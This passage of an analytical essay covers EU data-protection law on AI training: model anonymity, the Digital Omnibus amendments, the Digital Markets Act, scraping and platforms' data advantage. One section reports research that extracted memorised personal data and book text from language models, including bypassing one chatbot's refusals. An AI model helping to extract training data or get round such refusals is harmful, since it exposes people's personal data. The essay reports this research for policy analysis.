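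The EDPB also thinks some models can never be anonymous, including one designed to answer questions about specific people with personal data from its training. Meta may have difficulty showing that its model is anonymous, because it wants its assistant to have "hyper-local knowledge", and local knowledge includes facts about individuals, such as who runs a bakery.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as a reasonable means. The HmbBfDI argued that extraction takes rare expertise, requires the original training data to check the results, and may be a crime in Germany. The argument about training data does not help Meta, which has that data, and a person can recognise her own phone number without it. In July 2026 the EDPB addressed the argument about illegality in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which would let regulators generally assume that people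 obey the law unless evidence shows a concrete risk that they will break it. The EDPB also warned against relying on a lack of motive, since motives change and identification can happen by accident.

Between the EDPB's opinion and this draft, the Court of Justice ruled on when data can identify a person. The case, summarised in CJEU's *EDPS v SRB (Concept of personal data)* (2025), concerned the Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks. The board had collected comments from a Spanish bank's former shareholders and creditors. It then passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, which means that Deloitte could not tell from the comments alone who had written them. On 4 September 2025 the Court held that:

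- a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expressed it;
- pseudonymised data are not personal data for everyone in all cases, because some recipients may be unable to identify anyone;
- the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on whether the organisation that collected the data could identify them, not on whether the recipient can.

The judgment interpreted the data-protection rules for EU institutions, whose definition of personal data matches the GDPR's, and it did not concern AI. It would most likely make the answer depend on who holds the model. A café owner who uses a chatbot to write menus may have no realistic way of extracting personal data from it, whereas Meta has the model, the posts and the engineers. The woman in Hamburg would exercise her rights against Meta, so Meta's position should matter most to her. Applying the judgment this way would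 extend the Court's reasoning from the duty to inform to objection and erasure, a step the Court has not yet taken.

Publishing a model makes it harder to show that the model is anonymous. The EDPB's 2026 draft cites a case about an EU press release. Because the release was meant for investigative journalists, the Court considered what they could find out. By the same logic, a developer that lets anyone download a model has to consider what the most capable users could extract from it.

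Other positions fall between Hamburg's and a presumption that every model contains personal data. The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) treats the prompt as the means of identification and would assess, for each application, how likely people are to enter a prompt that produces the data. Germany's federal regulator, the BfDI (2025), opened a consultation in July 2025 by stating that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

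Hamburg's own position had shifted by then. Its commissioner reportedly changed position at the Cologne hearing, and the authority told users on 27 May 2025 that training data is "irrevocably incorporated into artificial intelligence models". That statement is consistent with the 2024 paper if a model keeps the influence of a post without keeping personal data. This is probably true for many posts, but experiments show that it is not true for all of them.

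### What researchers have extracted from language models

Both the EDPB and the HmbBfDI cite *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, a 2021 study by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-2 model write 600,000 passages, chose 1,800 that looked memorised, and confirmed with OpenAI's help that 604 were copied from the training data. Of these, 46 contained the names of people who were not in the news and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. Some of the copied text came from a single document, though that document might repeat it many times.

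Two years later, Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted more than 10,000 distinct training passages from ChatGPT for about $200 in fees. About 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal details. The HmbBfDI objected that the $200 left out the researchers' time and expertise, and the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text. The objection is fair as to what an ordinary user could do, but much of that effort went into proving that the passages were copies, which someone looking for a particular person's address might not need to do.

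More recent studies have used books, whose text researchers can easily check. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues tested models that anyone can download. They gave each model a short passage from a book and calculated how likely it was to continue with exactly the next 50 tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters had a likelihood above one half for about 42% of the first Harry Potter book. It had memorised very little of most other books.

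Meta trained that model on about 15 trillion tokens, or more than 200 for each parameter. The model could not have stored all of that text, which supports Hamburg's description of models in general. But that ratio is an average, so a model could still store some passages almost completely.

Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues reported in January 2026 that commercial chatbots could do the same despite their safeguards. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced about 77% of the Harry Potter book nearly word for word, and xAI's Grok 3 about 70%. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced about 96% after the researchers bypassed its refusals, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stopped at 4%. These large differences suggest that how much a chatbot reproduces depends heavily on what its developer does, though newer models have since replaced all four.

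Most Facebook comments appear on the web only once, unlike the text of a famous book, so the Cologne court was probably right that a model is unlikely to repeat a typical comment unchanged. The risk is greater for text that people copy, such as a viral post or a phone number that a tradesman adds to every comment. Larger models also tend to memorise more, so a low rate in one model does not guarantee a low rate in its successor. None of these experiments measured how much a model retains of Europeans' social media posts, which Meta could test more easily than anyone else.

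### Photos in image generators and recognition models

Carlini and another group of colleagues showed in 2023 that Stable Diffusion, a model that creates pictures from written descriptions, can reproduce photos of people from its training data. They selected the 350,000 images that appeared most often in that data, generated 500 pictures from each image's caption, and looked for near-copies. They found 109, or about one for every 3,200 images selected. More than half showed a recognisable person as the main subject.

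The risk for an ordinary holiday photo is lower than that rate, because the researchers chose images with many duplicates. When they tried 10,000 unusual images, they extracted none from Stable Diffusion. But they recovered three of 500 unusual images from Google's Imagen, and each of those three appeared only once in the training data. Removing duplicates therefore reduces the risk but does not protect everyone.

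Meta's researchers have trained hashtag models, SEER and DINOv3 on Instagram photos since 2018, but none of these models produces a photo that someone could compare with the original. A hashtag model produces a list of probable tags, while SEER and DINOv3 produce a list of numbers describing the picture.

Recognition models can still reveal something about their training data. In a 2015 study that the EDPB cites, Matt Fredrikson and colleagues reconstructed recognisable faces from a small face-recognition system, using only a person's name and access to the model. That system was designed to identify 40 specific people and had a separate output for each, whereas a model that sorts photos into "beach" and "brown bear" has no output for an individual woman in a beach photo.

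A 2023 experiment by Casey Meehan and colleagues, some of them at Meta, is closer to SEER. They trained two self-supervised models on separate halves of a set of ImageNet photos. They then gave both models only the backgrounds of photos from the first half and tried to guess the missing object from each model's output. Correct guesses from the second model could come only from general patterns, such as water suggesting a swan. The first model did better on some photos, so it had retained something about those particular photos. Standard tests of model quality did not reveal this.

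The EDPB's 2026 draft on anonymisation contains a similar test. To find out whether an inference about John Smith comes from his own data, an organisation can compare the results with and without that data. If the inference works equally well without it, it rests on knowledge about people in general. Training a second large model for each person who asks would be extremely expensive, but a platform could train two smaller models on different groups of users and estimate how much the models retain.

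Based on this evidence, a regulator should be much more willing to accept that a recognition model is anonymous than an image generator or chatbot.

### Removing someone from a model

Article 17 contains no exception for personal data that is technically difficult to erase. Malta's Information and Data Protection Commissioner warned in April 2025 that irreversible training may therefore conflict with the right to erasure.

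The only certain remedy is to delete the person's data from the training set and retrain the model from scratch. Meta reported using about 7 million processor hours to train the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. At a hypothetical price of $2 an hour, retraining it would cost about $14 million, which a regulator is unlikely to order over a single photo. But a company that is training a new model anyway can honour all the objections it has received since it trained the last one at little extra cost.

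For the woman in Hamburg, the next training run therefore matters most. The direct influence of her posts disappears if Meta trains the new model from scratch without them, but some of it carries over if Meta continues training an existing model. Meta assured the Cologne court that information would gradually fade from its models, which is hard to assess without knowing how it builds each version. Retraining also does not change copies of a published model that people have already downloaded.

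Researchers have looked for a cheaper solution in approximate unlearning, which adjusts a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. In 2024 Weijia Shi and colleagues tested eight methods on models that had learned news articles and Harry Potter books. Most reduced verbatim copying, but only one avoided leaving strong signs of which texts it was meant to remove. The methods often made the model worse at other tasks. They also worked poorly when removal requests came one after another, which is a serious drawback for a platform that receives objections every day.

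Forgotten material can also return. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that models still retained about 21% of what they should have forgotten after unlearning with methods designed to preserve their general abilities. When the researchers compressed the models, as developers routinely do to run them on cheaper hardware, the figure rose to 83%. The methods had apparently hidden much of the information without removing it.

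Output filters check what a model produces and block, for example, anything that looks like a private phone number, without removing anything from the model itself. The EDPB's 2024 opinion notes that such measures can make it harder to obtain personal data by asking the model questions, but may do nothing to stop someone with direct access to it. To filter out one person's data, the company has to keep her name on a list, and blocking the name affects everyone who shares it.

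In its July 2026 draft on scraping, the EDPB nevertheless relies heavily on filters for sensitive data that developers scrape by accident. Under certain conditions, it would apply the Court's lenient 2019 ruling on search engines to these developers. They would have to delete such data from their datasets when they find it or receive a plausible request, and filter and monitor their models' output. In the longer term, they should consider unlearning, which might replace filters or retraining if it could guarantee deletion.

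Privacy World objects to the comparison with search engines, arguing that the Court was lenient because a search engine can remove a result for one person, who can check that it has gone. A filter leaves the data in the model and only stops it from showing. The objection is persuasive for erasure. But when interests are balanced, a filter that works should count somewhat in the company's favour, since much of the harm to the woman in Hamburg would come from strangers seeing her data. It should count far less if the company also publishes the model.

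A developer can also limit memorisation in advance through differential privacy, which caps the effect of each training example and adds random noise. Google used it to train VaultGemma, a billion-parameter language model released in September 2025, and found no detectable memorisation. By Google's comparison, the model performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The privacy guarantee covered each stretch of about a thousand tokens separately, rather than everything one person had written. Someone who had repeated her address in hundreds of posts would need a guarantee covering all of them together, which would require more noise or much more data from other users.

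## The proposal to write AI training into the GDPR

The GDPR does not mention AI training, so courts and regulators have had to apply its general rules. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding rules written for AI as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. The member states' governments, which meet in the Council of the EU, agreed on their version on 21 October 2026, according to the Council's press release *Digital rulebook* (2026). The rules are not yet law, because the European Parliament still has to adopt a position and then negotiate a common text with the Council.

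Until the proposal takes effect, the current GDPR applies to Meta, X and LinkedIn. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Daten-Omnibus* that only the part of the package that postponed deadlines in the Artificial Intelligence Act is in force.

### The Commission's Article 88c

The Commission's proposed Article 88c would confirm that a company can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, unless another law explicitly requires consent. The law firm Osborne Clarke explains that this would help a company only with the first step of the three-step test. The company would still have to pass the necessity and balancing steps on the facts of its own case.

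Article 88c would not resolve the main disagreements over Meta's training, which are about old posts and users' expectations, because it addresses the first step, which hardly anyone contested. *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, a legal analysis from ztfr.eu, concludes that the article "clarifies, but it does not transform".

The Commission also listed safeguards that would require companies to limit the personal data they select and train on, prevent a model from disclosing data it has retained, tell people more about the processing, and give them an unconditional right to object. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* counts this right among the main conditions. The present right to object in Article 21 is conditional, and the EDPB currently treats an unconditional opt-out as an extra measure in a company's favour. The Commission's text would make it a legal duty, but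 would not solve the problem of objections made after training.

### How the article disappeared and came back

Several governments disliked the proposal at first. In March 2026 Latvia objected that a rule for a single technology would undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies, in comments published in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026). A compromise draft of 15 April rejected the proposed Article 88c, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* described the rejection as final.

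Five weeks later, a new draft again suggested that AI developers may rely on legitimate interest, according to Tar and Newman's *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* (2026). The new language was probably in a recital, which is not binding as an article is. In the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026), Denmark was still complaining in early June about the removal of Article 88c. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to reform, also complained that much of what was left had moved into recitals and EDPB guidance.

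The governments were due to agree on a position at the end of June. Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026) by the industry association AAVIT. Ireland took over the Council's rotating presidency in July, and by September its draft again contained a separate article on AI, now numbered 88bis. The member states' ambassadors examined the Irish text on 7 October but did not adopt it. Two weeks later they agreed on a 179-page revision, document 14756/26 (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026).

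### The two versions compared

The right-hand column follows the accounts of the agreed text by Cornelißen and noyb.

| | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What a company may do | Develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest | The same |
| Balancing test | Remains, and the article repeats it | Remains, through the reference to Article 6(1)(f) |
| Safeguards | Data minimisation, protection of data the model retains, more transparency | Safeguards for all AI processing, with a reference to the general duties in Article 24 |
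| Right to object | Unconditional | The right in Article 21, whatever the legal basis |
| Sensitive data left in training sets | New exception; the company must remove the data it finds, or keep them out of outputs if removal takes disproportionate effort | Exception only for incidental and residual data; the company must delete what it finds, or block it if deletion is technically impossible |
| Definition of personal data | Narrower | Unchanged, with a new article on pseudonymised data |

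The Council's right to object is broader than the Commission's but weaker. Article 21 does not currently cover processing that a company bases on a contract. If, as Cornelißen writes, the Council would apply the right to AI processing on any legal basis, a company could not avoid objections by arguing that its terms of service require the training. But a reference to Article 21 also brings in that article's conditions, so a platform could ask users for their reasons and refuse some objections, which the Commission's version would not allow.

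### Whether training would become automatically lawful

The strongest criticism comes from noyb, whose *AI* (2026) argued two days after the agreement that the Council's text would automatically make processing personal data "in the context of AI" lawful. Max Schrems called this "digital expropriation" and said companies could make almost unlimited use of everything they had collected over decades, including old social media posts.

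The word "automatically" does not fit the text as Cornelißen describes it. Article 88bis refers to Article 6(1)(f), which contains the three-step test. Rudl (2026) also reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Article 6 would remain the legal basis. A platform that failed the test therefore could not rely on Article 88bis instead. The rules on purpose limitation and data minimisation would still apply.

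noyb's own wording is less consistent than its headline claim. In the October statement, Schrems also said that the profits of AI companies would "typically" prevail, which is a prediction about how the balancing would turn out. A month earlier, noyb's *KI* (2026) had argued both that companies would no longer have to balance interests in each case and that the balancing would nearly always favour AI. The second statement makes sense only if the balancing continues.

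The criticism is more persuasive as a prediction. The Cologne court already relied on a general aim in the Artificial Intelligence Act to give Meta's interest extra weight, and an article on AI in the GDPR itself would give a company a much better argument for that weight. In the case of the 2012 beach photo, a platform could say that legislators had considered this use and decided to facilitate it. However, the Court of Justice interprets the GDPR in the light of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects personal data, so a reading under which AI companies always won would be open to challenge.

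noyb also points out that Articles 21 and 24 would apply even if Article 88bis did not mention them. For training based on legitimate interest, which is what Meta and LinkedIn do, that is correct. The Council's reference to these articles adds something only where a company relies on another legal basis. For users of those two networks, the Commission's unconditional right to object would have been the more valuable safeguard.

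### Sensitive data left in training sets

The planned exception for sensitive data could change the law more than Article 88bis itself. At present, a platform that trains on posts revealing a third party's health or sexual orientation usually has to rely on the Cologne court's disputed view that the GDPR's ban on processing such data applies only after a request for removal.

Under the Commission's proposal, a company would have to take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data. If it still found such data in its dataset or model, it would have to remove them. If removal took disproportionate effort, it could keep the data but would have to prevent the model from using them in its output and third parties from obtaining them.

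The Council narrowed the exception. According to a Council of the EU document, the presidency sent the other governments a note suggesting that the exception be limited to "incidental and residual" processing. The note describes a company that processes sensitive data in the course of its main activity without setting out to do so. A May 2026 draft also excluded what people type into a chatbot from the exception, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. This exclusion would matter for Meta, which trains on conversations with its assistant, but Cornelißen's summary of the October text does not mention it.

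In the earlier example, a platform's filter misses 100,000 sensitive posts, which on a literal reading of the present ban makes the whole dataset unlawful. The planned exception would let the platform train on the dataset but require it to delete any of those posts it later found. The stranger in the background of the Pride photo would lose the protection of the explicit-consent rule, though in practice that rule has not kept such photos out of training. The new duty to delete would at least apply whenever the platform found the photo, even if the stranger didn't know about it.

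A company that must act on sensitive data only after finding it has little reason to search for it. The Commission's requirement to avoid collecting such data is meant to prevent this, but its effectiveness would depend largely on how thorough a filter regulators demanded. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as incidental for a social network. Meta can be certain that billions of posts include sensitive ones, but it does not seek them out, and the presidency's note treats intention as the deciding factor. A platform that knowingly included posts from a public support group for cancer patients would find it harder to call that data incidental.

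### Pseudonymised data

The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. Information would not count as personal for an organisation that could not itself identify the person, even if someone else could. In a press release by the EDPB and EDPS (2026), EDPB chair Anu Talus urged legislators to reject the change, saying it risked "significantly weakening individual data protection". The EDPS, or European Data Protection Supervisor, oversees the EU institutions' own use of personal data.

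The Council kept the existing definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that governments had opposed the change since February. The Council's text includes part of the idea in a new Article 25a, under which pseudonymised data would not be personal data for a third party that cannot identify the people behind them. If that third party passed the data to someone who could identify them, this would again count as processing personal data. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) shows that the presidency added this clarification in June. A firm that processes data on another company's behalf would always be subject to the GDPR.

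This article largely follows the Court of Justice's 2025 judgment on the Single Resolution Board. It would do little for a platform that trains on its own users' posts, since the platform knows whose accounts they came from. It matters more to a developer that buys posts from a forum with the usernames removed. Even then, if the posts are public, the developer may be able to find the author by pasting a sentence into a search engine, in which case the posts would remain personal data for the developer. A face in a photo raises the same difficulty.

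### Whether legislation is needed

The EDPB and EDPS gave their view of the whole package on 10 February 2026 in the *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion on Digital Omnibus* (2026). They considered Article 88c unnecessary because the EDPB's 2024 opinion already accepts legitimate interest in some cases (EDPB, *Digital Omnibus*). *A view from Brussels*, a column from the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, reports that the regulators wanted legislators to clarify the conditions for using the article if they kept it. But the regulators welcomed the exception for sensitive data, subject to conditions, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton.

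Supporters see more value in a written rule. The Brussels think tank CERRE argues in *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) that putting legitimate interest into the GDPR would remove "significant legal uncertainty that has hindered European AI development". Courts do not have to follow an EDPB opinion, but they would have to apply an article of the GDPR. A company deciding whether to invest in a European product could then at least rule out a judgment that training always requires consent.

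That is a real gain, but the risk it covers was already fairly small after the EDPB's opinion and the Cologne ruling. Companies worry most about whether their own balancing test will survive a challenge, and neither version of the article would settle that. CERRE itself warns that other parts of the Omnibus could bring back uncertainty. Lokke Moerel, a lawyer cited by White, thinks the Commission's original proposals on AI training would create more issues than they simplify.

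Robin Berjon, a technology strategist, agrees with supporters that Europe needs simpler rules but argues in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* that the AI provisions would have the opposite effect. Berjon says they introduce new uncertainty, which large companies with big legal departments can manage more easily than small ones. The proposed test does depend on terms that are open to dispute, such as "incidental" data and "appropriate" safeguards. But the present GDPR also requires a balancing test, and its rules on sensitive data are, if anything, harder to apply to a large dataset.

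Other critics object to the policy itself. In September 2026 the European teachers' unions urged governments to reject Article 88bis, which they said would let large technology companies exploit students' and educators' data (ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026)). EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, had welcomed the deletions in the Council's first compromise but still wanted legislators to reject the entire Omnibus (*The Digital Omnibus* (2026)). noyb complains that the Commission used a fast procedure without assessing the effect on fundamental rights. This complaint has some merit, because the Commission justified the procedure by presenting the changes as simplification, but an exception to the ban on processing sensitive data does more than simplify the law.

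### How Germany voted

Accounts differ on how Germany voted in the Council. noyb wrote that the Council had approved the AI rules "with the support of Germany and other EU powerhouses". Rudl, writing for the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Neither cites an official voting record.

Both accounts could be right if noyb meant the AI article and Rudl meant the vote on the whole package. Germany's reported objections had little to do with AI. It wanted stronger protection for trade secrets, a prior assessment of the proposed cookie rules and a shorter ban on websites repeating a request for cookie consent. On AI, noyb itself had reported in September that Germany applauded the Irish proposal and wanted to go further by restricting people's rights to information and correction. In its March 2026 comments, in the Council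 of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), Germany also favoured a lighter GDPR, with exemptions for smaller businesses and low-risk processing. Its vote against the package is therefore poor evidence that it would resist Article 88bis in the negotiations.

The three countries could not have stopped the text in any case, because a blocking minority in the Council normally needs at least four.

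### The position in Parliament

Parliament may be harder to persuade. Its political camps were still far apart in early October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026). Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the proposal. Rijo reports that noyb judged 248 of the amendments from the centre-right European People's Party, the largest group, to weaken privacy. These amendments may not win a majority.

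Rudl and Cornelißen both expect Parliament to adopt its position in February 2027. This would miss the deadline of the heads of state and government, who had called for agreement on all pending simplification packages before the end of 2026. The Council announced that the Irish presidency would lead the negotiations, but Ireland's term ends on 31 December, so the task would fall to Lithuania. Parliament or the Council could still insist on changes to the article on AI training, including the unconditional right to object that the Commission proposed.

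## What the limits do to large platforms' data advantage

Europe's limits on AI training could weaken large platforms' competitive position by keeping them from using posts that only they hold. But the limits could also protect those platforms, which can train on their own users' posts after offering an opt-out, while companies without a social network struggle to get the same posts lawfully.

noyb argued in October 2026 that loosening the limits through the planned GDPR amendment would mainly help companies that have already collected huge amounts of Europeans' data, because most European firms have neither that much data nor the capital to compete. Berjon also expects the amendment to favour foreign incumbents over European challengers. Whether they are right depends partly on how much social media posts improve a model, which researchers have measured much better for photos than for text.

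### What Instagram photos add to an image model

Meta could draw on about 17 billion public Instagram images for its DINOv3 recognition model. Siméoni and colleagues tested how best to use them by training the same kind of model on four datasets. On iNaturalist, a test of identifying plant and animal species, the model trained on unselected images scored 70.1%. The model trained on images chosen for variety scored 81.3%, and the one trained on images chosen for their resemblance to existing research datasets scored 86.0%. The final mixture, which combined both methods and added some public datasets, reached 87.0%. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects at unusual angles, the four scores ranged only from 70.3% to 72.8%.

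These models saw only a small part of the pool. The comparison ran for 200,000 training steps. If each step used 4,096 images, as in the main training run, a model processed

200,000 × 4,096 ≈ 820 million images,

which is less than 5% of 17 billion. Even the main run's first million steps covered only about 4.1 billion images, or a quarter of the pool, counting repeats. Meta therefore benefited from the size of its pool mainly because it had more to choose from. A program looking for photos of a rare orchid will find more of them among 17 billion images than among 1 billion. The comparison does not show whether photos from the open web would have worked as well, because all four datasets drew mainly on Instagram.

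LingBot-Vision, a model from the robotics company Robbyant, offers some evidence on that point. In *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception*, published in July 2026, Fu, Tan and colleagues describe training it on about 161 million images, most of them selected from 2 billion web images and the rest taken from public datasets. They also changed the training method. Their program finds boundaries in each image, such as the edge of a table, hides those parts from the network and makes it predict them from their surroundings.

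The table compares LingBot-Vision with DINOv3 and with DINOv2, an older Meta model trained on web images. DINOv3 is about six times as large as the other two.

| Test | LingBot-Vision (161 million images) | DINOv3 (1.7 billion) | DINOv2 (142 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth indoors, NYUv2 (error; lower is better) | 0.296 | 0.309 | 0.372 |
| Depth from a car, KITTI (error; lower is better) | 2.552 | 2.346 | 2.624 |
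| Outlining objects, ADE20K | 53.5 | 55.9 | 49.5 |
| Outlining objects in streets, Cityscapes | 79.6 | 81.1 | 75.6 |
| Outlining objects, VOC | 87.5 | 86.6 | 83.1 |
| Following objects in video, DAVIS | 70.0 | 71.1 | 63.9 |
| Following objects in video, YouTube-VOS | 73.5 | 74.1 | 65.6 |
| Recognising the subject, ImageNet | 86.3% | 87.9% | 87.0% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that the gains of their model, LingBot-Vision, seem to come from the training objective "rather than from a data advantage". They make this claim only for dense tasks, in which a model has to predict something about every part of an image, such as how far away it is. LingBot-Vision was less accurate than both Meta models at recognising what an ImageNet photo shows. It beat DINOv3 on only two of the other seven tests, though it usually came close.

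A smaller experiment by Fu and colleagues supports their explanation. They trained networks of the same design on the same ImageNet photos, with and without the boundary task, and adding the task raised the share of accurate depth estimates from 81.4% to 84.4%. Since the photos were identical, the method must account for the gain. But they did not train LingBot-Vision on a larger collection, so it might have improved further with as many images as DINOv3 had. They also looked for web images similar to those in several of the test datasets, which probably made a small collection more useful for training.

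In image recognition, the limits do little to weaken or protect Meta. A company with no access to Instagram can come close to DINOv3 on most of these tests, and Meta can replace European photos with others with little loss of general accuracy. DINOv3 was trained on about twelve times as many images as DINOv2 but was only 0.9 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet. Rivals can also use the models Meta publishes. Robbyant's researchers used DINOv2 to help select their web images, and other developers can download DINOv3 without needing access to Instagram photos.

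Instagram's photos may be worth more for rare local subjects, or for generating realistic pictures of people, which none of these tests measured.

### European languages, places and culture

Meta says it needs Europeans' posts to make its AI understand Europe. Some experiments support the general idea that leaving out regional data does harm. *No Filter*, a 2024 study by Angéline Pouget and colleagues at Google DeepMind, examined models that learn from images and their captions. Developers often keep only English captions. The study found that this improved models' scores on popular tests such as ImageNet but made them worse at recognising things from other cultures and from poorer households. Training first on captions from all over the world, then on English ones, avoided much of the loss.

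An English-only filter removes far more than Meta's exclusion of European users did. The filter would drop a Greek caption wherever its author lived, whereas Meta's "non-EU" image datasets could include Greek posts from Melbourne. Pouget and colleagues' results are good evidence that a model needs examples from many cultures, but because they took their images from the web, the results do not show that those examples have to come from a social network.

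For text, the need for local data probably depends on the language. For *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023), Tyler Chang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 small language models in over 250 languages. When a language had little text, adding a moderate amount of text in other languages helped as much as adding up to 33% more text in that language. Text in similar languages helped most. A developer can therefore replace some missing Maltese text, but not most of it, with text in related languages. Models of widely used languages did worse when the researchers added text in other languages. The models had at most 45 million parameters, so much larger ones may behave differently.

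Meta's data advantage is likely to be greatest in languages with few speakers. A model can learn standard German or French from the vast amount of text in books, newspapers and websites, and Facebook posts would mostly add dialect, slang and local news. In Maltese, public posts could make up a substantial share of all the informal text a developer could find, so an opt-out or a consent rule could also remove a large part of the useful material.

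*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, a 2025 study by Dongyang Fan and colleagues, compared language models with 1.5 billion parameters trained with and without data from websites that block AI crawlers. Excluding those sites made almost no difference to general knowledge, but excluding major publishers harmed performance in specialised fields such as biomedicine. The study did not test knowledge of village festivals or regional jokes, which Meta expects to gain from posts.

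### Combining Facebook and Instagram

The *Digital Markets Act* (DMA) addresses the advantage of owning several large services more directly than the GDPR does. It applies to "gatekeepers", companies that the European Commission has designated because businesses depend on their services to reach customers. Under Article 5(2), a gatekeeper needs users' consent before it may, among other things:

- combine personal data from one of its designated services with personal data from its other services or from third parties;
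- use personal data from a designated service in another service that it provides separately, or the other way round.

Meta is a gatekeeper, and so is Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn. The Commission decided in October 2024 not to designate X as one, so Article 5(2) does not apply when X trains Grok on its users' posts.

The Commission fined Meta under this article in April 2025 for making users choose between paying and accepting personalised advertising. Wolters Kluwer's *Great Expectations Placed on the Draft of the EDPB-EC's Joint Guidelines*, a legal analysis, notes that the Commission justified stricter requirements for gatekeepers by citing their data advantages over the businesses that use their services.

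The Cologne court rejected the consumer association's claim that Meta's training breached Article 5(2). The judges took "combining" to mean deliberately linking data about the same person, which Meta would not be doing when it mixed partly de-identified fragments of Facebook and Instagram posts. They gave these reasons:

1. Article 5 is a closed list of specific prohibitions, so a court should not extend it to every practice that gives a gatekeeper an advantage.
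2. The ban grew out of the German competition authority's case against Facebook, which concerned profiles of individual users.
3. The legislators did not have AI training in mind.
4. A user can make a combination lawful by consenting, which the judges thought made sense only if the combined data are all hers.

The fourth reason is weak because consent can work for data about many people. Meta could ask each user whether it may include their posts in the common training set and leave out the posts of those who refuse.

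The judges acknowledged that some German scholars regard pooling data for AI training as combining it. They also accepted that one aim of the ban, preventing gatekeepers from exploiting the benefits of pooled data, applies to such training. But they did not think this was enough to bring the training within the ban's wording. They could not ask the Commission for its opinion because the proceedings were expedited.

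The judges found some support in the Commission's April 2025 decision, which describes combining as concerning data about the same person. Meta had shown them only extracts, and they noted that they could not tell from these whether the description was meant to be complete. Freshfields goes further, writing that the Commission distinguished linked user data from de-identified data used for purposes such as AI training. The judgment does not mention this distinction.

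The ruling does not clearly conflict with the German competition authority's 2019 decision, which prohibited Facebook from combining data across services without consent, though PPC Land argues that it directly contradicts that decision. In the earlier case, Facebook had been linking data to individual accounts, and the judges cited this to explain why mixing unlinked posts is different.

The association did not invoke the separate ban on using data from one service in another, which the Norwegian Consumer Council raised in its own complaint, so the judges did not apply it. The association probably missed an opportunity, because the ban seems to apply whether or not Meta links a person's posts together, if Meta AI counts as a separate service. Meta could argue that the assistant is a feature of Facebook and Instagram, which is how many people encounter it.

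In October 2025 the Commission and the EDPB published draft guidelines on how the DMA and the GDPR interact. Under the draft, as Wolters Kluwer summarises it, a gatekeeper cannot rely on legitimate interest for anything that Article 5(2) covers. It must ask for separate consent for each purpose and offer a less personalised but equivalent service to users who refuse. So if the Cologne court's reading of Article 5(2) is wrong, Meta's opt-out would not be enough, however well it worked.

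The draft guidelines do not specify whether they cover AI training. Wolters Kluwer criticises this omission because gatekeepers are already adding AI features to their services in Europe. Taylor Wessing thinks training is arguably a form of "service development", a term used in the draft, and that it needs consent if it combines the same user's data from different services. It is still unclear whether a training set combines a user's data if it contains their Facebook and Instagram posts but nothing links them. In March, the European Commission (2026) announced that it expected to adopt the final guidelines in the last quarter of the year.

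### How a rival could get the same posts

A company without a social network could scrape posts, buy them or ask users to transfer them.

Platforms' terms generally forbid scraping. Meta's terms require its permission for any automated collection, and in June 2025 X barred developers who use its official data feed from training large AI models on posts. Three months earlier, X had merged with xAI, which makes Grok, so the rule reserved X's posts for the company's own model. But contracts bind only those who accept them, and in January 2024 a US court ruled that Meta's terms did not prevent the company Bright Data from scraping public pages while logged out.

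In Europe, data-protection law may therefore be a greater obstacle to scrapers than platforms' terms. In its July 2026 draft, the EDPB suggests that developers leave out websites that clearly oppose scraping, for instance through a robots.txt file. Blocking scrapers also counts against outside developers in the balancing test, because it changes what users can expect. A platform can thus make its rivals' training harder to justify by editing its robots.txt file, while continuing to train on the same posts itself.

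Zyte's *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* warns that giving robots.txt legal force will create "accidental monopolies". Zyte has an interest here because it sells scraping tools, and the draft guidelines present excluding sites that object through robots.txt as only one of several possible measures. Its concern is still reasonable. Someone who posts on Facebook cannot edit Facebook's robots.txt file, so the file is poor evidence of what she wants. She might prefer to let a university train on her posts while keeping Meta from doing so.

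Even if a website permits scraping, a scraper is at a disadvantage in the balancing test because it usually has no contact with the people whose data it collects and cannot offer them as effective an opt-out as a platform can. It may be allowed to publish a general notice instead of informing each person individually, which saves money but does little to help it pass the test.

Treating platforms and scrapers differently can favour large companies, but there is a good privacy reason for it. An opt-out that reaches people protects them better than a notice on the website of a company they have never heard of, and Clearview AI's face-recognition database shows what a scraper can do with public photos.

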